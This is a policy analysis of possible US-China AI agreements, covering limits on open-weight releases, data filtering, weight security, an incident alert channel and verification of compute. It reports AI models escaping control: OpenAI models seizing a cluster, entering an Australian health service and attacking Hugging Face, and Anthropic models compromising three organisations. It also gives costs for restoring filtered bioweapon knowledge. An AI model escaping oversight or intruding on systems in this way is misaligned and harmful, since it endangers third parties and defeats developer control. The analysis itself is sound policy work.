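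A ban on open releases would also hurt China more than the United States. The leading American developers sell access to closed models, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have won users abroad with cheaper open ones. Chinese officials could reasonably see an American request for a ban as an attempt to remove competitors. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as giving Chinese testers access to closed American models.

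Beijing has not settled its position on open-weight models. In July 2026, Xi called for China to "encourage open source" and, in the same speech, to ensure that AI remains secure and controllable (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when they are accessed over the internet (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters but exempts those already published and grants automatic licences for future open releases. As drafted, the controls would not stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model.

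DeepSeek went further on its own on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy that requires separate approval before it releases a model's weights, even if the model is already available online. It will compare each model with others on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| DeepSeek's tier | Ability in a given area | Condition for publishing weights |
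|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model but below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, mitigation, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As a further condition, analysis showing a documented safety margin below critical thresholds |

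Testing without filters is an improvement because the tested model is closer to what a criminal would download. But the lowest tier is defined relative to models already published, so once any developer publishes a model that can help make a biological weapon, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one under standard procedures. This is defensible for a single company, since holding back would protect nobody if criminals already had something better. If every developer followed the same rule, though, one careless release would loosen the standard for all of them. A promise between states would therefore need a fixed limit on what published models can do.

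According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety analyses. American officials could check whether a new model came with the promised statement about its risks, but they could not easily show that the experts had judged wrongly. Beijing could make the policy a more useful assurance by turning it into law and letting foreign experts see the tests.

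A promise to delay publishing a model's weights might be easier to agree on than a ban on publishing them. In August 2026, IFP expected that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare. If developers gave security teams a new model six months before publishing its weights, the teams could use it to find and fix many flaws first. A delay would help less against biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take longer to develop and manufacture than attacks do.

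### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers could publish weights more safely if their models never learned the dangerous material. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to dangerous biology. The strictest version of its automated filter removed every document that contained at least two suspect terms, about 8% of the collection. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the dangerous knowledge, and their scores in other subjects did not suffer.

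O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. That is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

The barrier looks much lower when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this filter would take about $50 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur with a rented chip, but not a state or a well-funded group with trained biologists.

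The cost of restoring the knowledge should rise with the size of the model. If it rose in proportion, a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size at which China's draft controls would begin, would need about $14,500 of computing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suggest a way to raise the cost further. Besides leaving medical text out, they trained a model to predict it badly, and restoring the ability then took over 20 times as much further training. Multiplying $14,500 by 20 gives $290,000, which would put off more attackers. However, their model had only 1 billion parameters, so this figure for a model 2,000 times larger is little more than a guess.

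Filtering worked less well in specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein sequence models of up to 3 billion parameters on data that contained no viral proteins. The larger models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses but stayed about as good on other proteins. However, most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and the models lost almost nothing on the family that includes influenza. Further training on viral proteins, which cost $47 to $79, restored the largest model's general ability to model viral sequences.

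Even a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can use it if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered well. A second technique, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence they tested worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts found in few documents. It is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because skill at them draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer would want to remove.

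A promise could set a minimum cost for restoring a dangerous ability rather than require a particular method of preventing it: "Nobody will publish a model's weights if independent testers can restore ability *X* for less than $1 million." A rival could repeat the test on its own copy after the release, so it would not have to trust the developer's account of the training data. On the evidence above, no current data filter would meet this standard if the testers already had the right text. For closed models, IFP suggests that developers could one day prove to each other that they had left certain virology research out of their training data, without revealing the rest of the data, if filtering turns out to work.

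### Protecting weights from theft

A promise to check customers does little to prevent misuse if the state guards its model weights badly, because a thief can remove the safeguards. Yet the state with the most reason to ask for good security may also be the most likely thief. Chinese officials want American weights kept from terrorists, but Chinese intelligence agencies presumably want to obtain the weights for China. China also worries about theft of its own models. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to their models.

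The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Rough limit of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, $10,000 |
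| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The security that companies have publicly described falls short of the top of this scale. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which puts its goal at roughly level 3. RAND thought that keeping out the most capable states would take years of further investment. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models took over one of its computing clusters, which suggests that its defences against an attacker already inside were weak. In August, IFP was still asking the US government to agree on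 security guidelines and test them in a government facility, which would itself be expensive.

The two governments' interests coincide on only part of the scale. China benefits if American companies reach level 3, because that would keep out most terrorists and criminals. It also benefits from level 4 if it fears that a third country might steal the weights. Level 5 would mainly keep out China. Washington has its own reasons to aim for that level, but Beijing doesn't need it as an assurance. A promise to reach level 3 or 4 would cover the shared danger and be easier to keep.

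A promise to protect model weights from theft is hard to verify, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief get past them. A rival's agents could test the defences by trying to break in, but if they succeeded, their government would have a strong incentive to keep quiet and use the weights. An inspector accepted by both sides could examine a site and report only whether it met the required standard. Each state would still have to trust the inspector not to reveal anything else, so the first inspections might take place at a purpose-built facility that holds no valuable weights.

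The two states could also promise not to steal each other's weights, but this would have the same problems as the 2015 agreement on cyber espionage. Weights are both a trade secret and a military asset. If a Chinese agency copied an American model to study its military uses, Beijing could say that it had kept Xi's 2015 promise to Obama, which covered only theft for commercial advantage.

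## Promises to warn a rival of AI incidents

Some accidents and thefts will happen even if both governments keep every promise to prevent them. A government can also promise to tell its rival quickly about any that happen, so that the rival can protect itself and does not mistake an accident for an attack. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese specialists warn that leaders might have only minutes to judge such an incident, for example if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network.

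A channel for sending warnings is only a confidence-building measure until the governments promise to use it. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up, but by mid-November neither had said publicly what either side must report.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks grew out of the May summit in Beijing, after which China announced an AI dialogue. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Treasury Secretary Bessent expected discussions of a protocol to keep powerful models from terrorists to start "within the next four to eight weeks". On 11 July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details.

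The United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The idea became public on 20 September, when Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, and that the official Chinese account mentioned AI but not the proposal.

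Beijing accepted within a week. After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced the incident channel and the dialogue, whose next round would be in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to "AI-related incidents", while the White House text, quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, but a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure could argue that it doesn't cover an ordinary model. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

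The leaders had apparently not settled how the AI channel would work. In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In his 10 November speech, he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

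Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Afterwards Bessent presented their understanding on human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement, but AsiaOne's report of his interview does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to set "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, but this is weak evidence because the site mostly repackages other outlets' news. As of early December, it is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned or whether the channel is working.

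### What a working channel needs

Both governments need to know which incidents they must report. Elmgren and Koh, who work on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, suggest defining an AI incident as an event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This is clearer than "national security event", which each government would interpret for itself. But whether an event meets the definition depends on how serious it is, which a developer may not know in the first few hours.

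It would also miss some incidents that a rival could easily misread. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, so the incident hardly required a large-scale response. But if the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for American espionage.

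A definition meant to prevent misunderstandings should therefore cover intrusions into the rival's systems even when they do little damage. The promise could read, "Each state will alert the other when an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered computers in the other's territory without permission, or when a developer has lost control of a frontier model and cannot show that it has contained the problem."

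The channel also needs named staff who can understand a technical warning and have the authority to send one at night without waiting for a minister. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI could run the American end, while China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese end. The State Department already runs a centre for exchanging notices about nuclear weapons, and CAISI has working relations with the leading developers. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments are quick to suspend military contacts during a quarrel.

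Companies run the models, so a government will often hear about an incident second-hand. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, as saying that private-sector involvement is a key element missing from the proposed system. The US government could promise to pass on news within an hour, but its warning would still come two weeks late if the company took two weeks to report. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A useful agreement would set two limits, for instance 12 hours for the company to tell its government and another 12 for the government to tell its rival.

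Finally, the two states need rules for what follows an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues, in an article that EconoTimes cites, that without such rules one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. At a minimum, the receiving state should confirm that it has understood the alert, and the sender should provide updates until the incident is over. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and leave arguments about blame to other forums. The two states could also promise not to exploit a weakness that an alert reveals. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing body that would write the shared definitions beforehand and review each incident afterwards.

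### The 1971 agreement and the hotlines

The closest precedent is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It covered all four requirements, though some only briefly.

| | 1971 agreement | AI incident channel, from public statements up to 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war | "AI-related incidents" (China) or "SI incidents" (United States) |
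| Who communicates | The two governments, mainly over the direct link between Washington and Moscow | Not stated |
| Time limit | Immediately | Promptly, according to Bessent |
| What happens next | The weapon's owner tries to disarm or destroy it, and either side may ask for information | Not stated |

The word "unexplained" is especially useful because it required a warning before anyone had found the cause. The agreement had no inspectors. It relied on a state wanting its rival to know that a nuclear launch or explosion was an accident. Each side also had to give notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond its territory towards the other. The AI equivalent might be notice before a developer runs a very large test of its models' hacking skills, although many companies would object to revealing their schedules.

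AI incidents are harder to cover with a warning agreement than nuclear ones. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and kept track of them, but a company may not notice that its model has escaped. AI incidents are also more common. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists cases from the summer of 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests. The 1971 agreement also contained obligations, while Lonergan describes the measures announced in September as voluntary confidence-building, with no enforcement or verification.

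China's record with hotlines is another reason for caution. Elmgren and Koh write that China did not answer calls from Washington after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate telephone link between the two defence ministries must be arranged 48 hours in advance. China did not use that link when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in 2023.

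Despite these failures, China might still heed a warning about AI. An interviewee in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) says that Beijing usually favours private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried about escalation. In 2022, at least, China stayed silent to show displeasure, whereas ignoring a warning about an AI system attacking Chinese networks would mainly hurt China. But an AI incident could happen during a political quarrel. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips only three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

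Sending alerts in writing, as the American and Soviet governments did over their direct link, can reduce this problem. A written message can inform officials who refuse to pick up a telephone, though the sender would not know whether they had understood it. Regular use should help too. Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled talks under that agreement after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so a narrow subject does not fully protect a dialogue from politics.

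### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Lim and Kok put the number of AI agents involved at 700. No alert channel existed at the time. If one had, whether the United States had to use it would have depended on which of the definitions discussed above applied.

Under the American proposal, Washington could have decided that the incident was not a national security event, because an American company's models had attacked another company based in the United States. Elmgren and Koh's definition fits better, because the models behaved unexpectedly and endangered other people's property. But officials could still have argued about whether the attack required a "large-scale response". The wording suggested earlier would have required an alert as soon as OpenAI knew that its models had escaped and could not show that it had contained them.

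China had a direct interest in the answer because Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, where an intruder might tamper with files that people download. The agents might also have moved on to Chinese networks.

With two 12-hour limits, Beijing would have heard within a day of OpenAI discovering the escape. An alert sent on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, would have told Chinese officials little they could not read in the news. A company that used all 15 days allowed in California might have reported even later.

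A detailed alert would have revealed that OpenAI had unreleased models capable of breaking into another company, and that its defences had failed, perhaps in a way that Chinese spies could exploit before anyone repaired them. American officials would rather keep both facts from China, so the first message should be short. The sender could report that an AI system had escaped its developer's control, when this happened, what kinds of computers it was attacking, how to recognise it and whom to contact, but leave out the model's name and the method of escape until OpenAI had fixed the problem. Since OpenAI soon disclosed the attack, such an early alert would have given away very little.

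A government cannot warn a rival about an AI escape that nobody has noticed. The German Marshall Fund notes that Anthropic found out only later that its models had compromised three other organisations in July, so even an honest government could not have reported everything that month.

### Whether an alert is cheap talk

One objection is that alerts aren't credible, because a state can send a false one as easily as a true one. It could attack its rival and blame a runaway model, or keep quiet about a dangerous accident.

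However, an early alert has some value because of its timing. A warning sent before the victim notices an intrusion helps the victim find the intruder and close the security gap, so an attacker would usually prefer not to send one. An attacker gives up much less by offering an excuse after the victim has complained.

Suppose Chinese officials detect an intrusion from an American data centre and think that an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe that the United States would send an early alert in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. These numbers are invented, but they show how much an alert could change the officials' minds:

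| Early alerts sent in | Chance of an attack if an alert came | Chance of an attack if none came |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of accidents, 10% of attacks | 11% | 82% |
| 30% of accidents, 10% of attacks | 25% | 56% |
| 80% of accidents, 80% of attacks | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows the case raised in the objection, where attackers send alerts as often as everyone else. The first row shows that when alerts are reliable, silence looks suspicious, so an accident that the developer failed to notice becomes more likely to provoke retaliation. A government that promises to send alerts should therefore make sure that its companies can detect escapes.

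An attacker could still send an early alert if its attack would finish within minutes, or if it wanted to distract the victim with a smaller incident elsewhere. The main deterrent is the risk that evidence will later contradict the report. Hugging Face, for instance, published its own technical timeline of the July attack, and a false American account would have had to match it to be believed.

The Soviet Union took a similar risk after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. It announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The delay damaged Soviet credibility, and within five months governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. But the risk to their credibility had not persuaded Soviet leaders to announce the accident sooner. An AI accident is also easier to hide than radioactive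 fallout, especially if it stays inside one laboratory. China might hide such an accident more easily than the United States, where employees and journalists often expose what companies want to keep secret.

Repeated honest reports can make later ones more believable. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States reports every incident and a 50% chance that it hides half of them. Chinese intelligence then learns of four incidents on its own and finds that the United States had reported all four. A government that hid half its incidents would have reported all four only one time in 16, so China should now think there is a 94% chance that the United States reports every incident. This works only if China has an independent way to learn about incidents. A good record is also weaker evidence of honesty in a major crisis, because a government could report small accidents honestly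 for years and lie when the stakes were high.

Both governments have the strongest reason to be honest when an accident has reached the other's networks, since a warning may prevent retaliation and the victim can check it against its own records. They have the least reason to be honest about the theft of model weights. Elmgren and Koh would use the channel for thefts by criminals and other private groups and handle attacks by states elsewhere. But in the first hours after a theft from an American company, Washington might not know who was responsible, and Chinese intelligence would be a main suspect. By alerting Beijing, Washington could reveal to the thief that the theft had been detected.

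## What verification has to show, and how hidden data centres are found

An incident alert depends largely on the sender's honesty, but a rival would want some way to check most other promises about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* defines verification as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. A state's own reports can contribute, but they do not replace outside checks, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers.

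### What a verifier must establish

A verifier has to establish that a state's declarations are accurate and leave out nothing important. Suppose China reports that a data centre in Inner Mongolia spent September running a tested model for customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would have American verifiers answer four questions. Did the data centre run that model? Did the model pass its tests? Did the operators leave any other work out of the report? Does China have other data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it has never declared?

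The last question is the hardest because answering it means proving an absence. China can prove it has a data centre by showing it to inspectors, but to prove it has no others it would have to show them every building that could hold one. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Finding a hidden data centre can establish a violation, but a search that finds nothing only makes a violation less likely.

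When a search finds no hidden data centre, the chance that one exists falls further if the search was a good one. To take invented numbers, suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden data centre. If their search had an 80% chance of finding such a site and they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 5%. If the search had only a 30% chance of finding it, the figure falls to about 15%. An honest state therefore benefits when its rival is good at searching, because a weak search leaves most of the suspicion in place.

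Checking can also expose secrets. Inspectors who look for chips on a military base will see the rest of the base, and a complete register of large clusters would show a rival which buildings to sabotage in a crisis. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. A Lawfare essay points to cryptographic methods that let a state prove the result of a calculation without revealing the data behind it. Such methods could help with declared data centres but not with finding hidden ones.

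### When checking is good enough

Verification has to reveal an important breach early enough for the other side to respond, but it does not have to catch every breach. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. The 2015 deal with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a weapon, so that others would have time to act.

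Nobody knows what the equivalent period would be for AI. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage thinks a state might complete some dangerous steps in hours or minutes, though the most dangerous might take months. An agreement can lengthen the warning time by limiting an earlier and slower step. Inspectors would have no chance of stopping a state from copying a finished model, but they might have a year to notice the construction of the data centre that trains it.

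### From a policy goal to a checkable claim

Negotiators have to turn a goal such as "nobody builds dangerously capable AI" into something inspectors can test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, discusses this problem. The steps below follow the general approach of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but their numbers are illustrative.

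1. **Choose something measurable.** Inspectors have no instrument for danger, so the two states agree on a stand-in: no training run above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the proposed FRONTIER Act would begin to apply.
2. **Convert it into hardware.** An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A forbidden run would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours, or 8,000 chips working for a year.
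3. **Decide which clusters to count.** Developers can train one model across several sites, so the reporting limit has to be well below 8,000 chips.
4. **Account for the declared chips.** A data centre with 20,000 H100s has 175 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors confirm how it used 130 million of them, the remaining 45 million are too few for a forbidden run.
5. **Look for undeclared chips.** The search has to be good enough to find a cluster that could supply the missing chip-hours.

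The resulting claim might read: "Last year, the chips we control had fewer than 69 million chip-hours whose use you have not verified." Unlike the original goal, this claim is either true or false.

It is also very demanding. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips implies that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, which would supply 17.5 billion chip-hours a year. A forbidden run would need only 0.4% of those hours. If China could combine leftover time from all its data centres, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the total. Limits on how much data can pass between sites would make the inspectors' task easier, because scattered chips could not then train a large model efficiently.

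Baker and colleagues point out that proving a state obeyed a technical rule does not prove that the rule prevents the harm. A fixed limit on training operations also allows more capable models as training methods improve.

### The main proposals for checking

Harack and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties cover that work too. They still concluded that states could verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute after about five years of serious effort, though not with what existed in 2025. The two sides would have to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build at least one data centre that both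 trust to run checks without leaking secrets.

Their assessment of other agreements varies. States could already verify a project in which they pool resources, since each would see what the project does. Within five years, they might also be able to verify joint detection of AI emergencies. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would still be hard to verify then, because the devices move around and armies will not let rivals examine them. Trump and Xi's reported understanding on military decisions belongs to this last group.

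Baker and colleagues describe six methods, or "layers", for checking large-scale computing. Each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and using several would make cheating harder.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Most detailed view | Rivals must trust the chips' makers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
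| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers and unsolved technical work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
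| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Needs no permission | Hard to show the evidence to others |

The last three are available now, but nobody can say how well they would work. The first three could eventually give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around them until researchers have made much more progress. The design also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not by itself enforce the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would require monitoring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

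Shih and colleagues group the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, the first appears to rely on people and institutions, the second on technical proofs about a computation, and the third on physical equipment. Shih and colleagues treat the approaches as complementary and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Neither government has endorsed the paper, and the two have agreed nothing in public on the subject, but the paper gives researchers on both sides common terms for discussing it.

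### Chips, megawatts and satellite images

All six layers depend on either knowing where the chips are or having a source who knows and is willing to talk. The most visible sign of a large cluster is the electricity it uses, nearly all of which becomes heat.

One H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. The processors, power supplies and switches around them add much more. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Over a year that comes to 1.3 terawatt-hours, roughly what 125,000 American homes use. At Huawei's Horinger data centre, the figures are 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. A secret cluster of comparable Chinese chips would therefore need about 40% more power for the same work and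 be easier to find.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip to examine how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. The table combines their findings with the training speed assumed above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What distinguishes the site | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
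| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large power supply and cooling plant | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Little: hospitals and hotels have similar cooling units | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | Almost nothing: it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 79 years |

A cluster of 10,000 chips stands out because it fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of those above. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of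 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody has tried to hide them.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but finding known data centres is easier than searching a whole country for hidden ones. If a country had a million industrial buildings and the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to investigate.

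The threshold will also shift as chips improve. If a new chip does four times as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt building can hold 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The limits in an agreement that relied on satellites would have to allow for this.

Outsiders already do some of this work in public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes an open database built from satellite images and permits. Epoch estimates a site's power partly from the number and size of its cooling fans. TechSpot reports Epoch's warning that the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. A site estimated at 100 megawatts could therefore be using 50 or 200. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods.

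Infrared images can show heat leaving a building, and electricity records can show which customers use a lot of power all day and night. Neither identifies AI by itself, because cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady demand. The US government has counted 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Electricity records are also of little use if the state that keeps them is cheating. The state could put a cluster inside an aluminium smelter that uses several times as much power, or generate electricity on site.

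### Underground, disguised or under the sea

Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

In an extreme case, a state could hide a data centre on the seabed, where water would carry away the heat. Teague and colleagues think infrared sensors would probably miss a working site except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might do slightly better but could struggle to identify the source of the sound. Supplying 150 megawatts by cable is well within existing engineering capabilities.

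Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a data centre in a sealed capsule. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Many repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a part by hand, which nobody can do inside the capsule. A state could install enough spare equipment to work around the failures, but this would be very expensive and slow.

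Construction would also attract attention. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables needed. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, so analysts could notice one working where no known project needs a cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land as ordinary industry. Such a site would be easier to repair, and many more contractors could build it.

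### Following the chips

Hidden data centres are hard to find, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN brief. Three companies make the special memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre.

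Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The data attribute another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. At the speeds assumed above, a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three days. Chips with known owners may still be in unknown places, since the sites in Epoch AI's database hold only about 15% of the world total.

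Smuggling makes China's compute harder to estimate. CNAS (2023) predicted that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press reports alone that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate is more than twice that. Forecasts of what a determined buyer can obtain illegally deserve little confidence. ChinaTalk also found that estimates of China's compute vary widely, and hoped that the US government had a better secret estimate.

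An agreement would have to give China a reason to declare its smuggled chips. If each declaration led to new indictments, Chinese companies would leave the chips off the register, and American inspectors could not tell sanctions evasion from a secret AI project. The United States might have to offer an amnesty for chips that enter monitored data centres.

Paper records of chips are easy to falsify. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto other machines. Inspectors who only read labels would have noticed nothing wrong. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* says that checking who uses American chips is nearly impossible once they reach China. That applies to exporters under today's rules, but inspectors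 with a right of entry could do much more, particularly if each chip had an identity harder to copy than a label.

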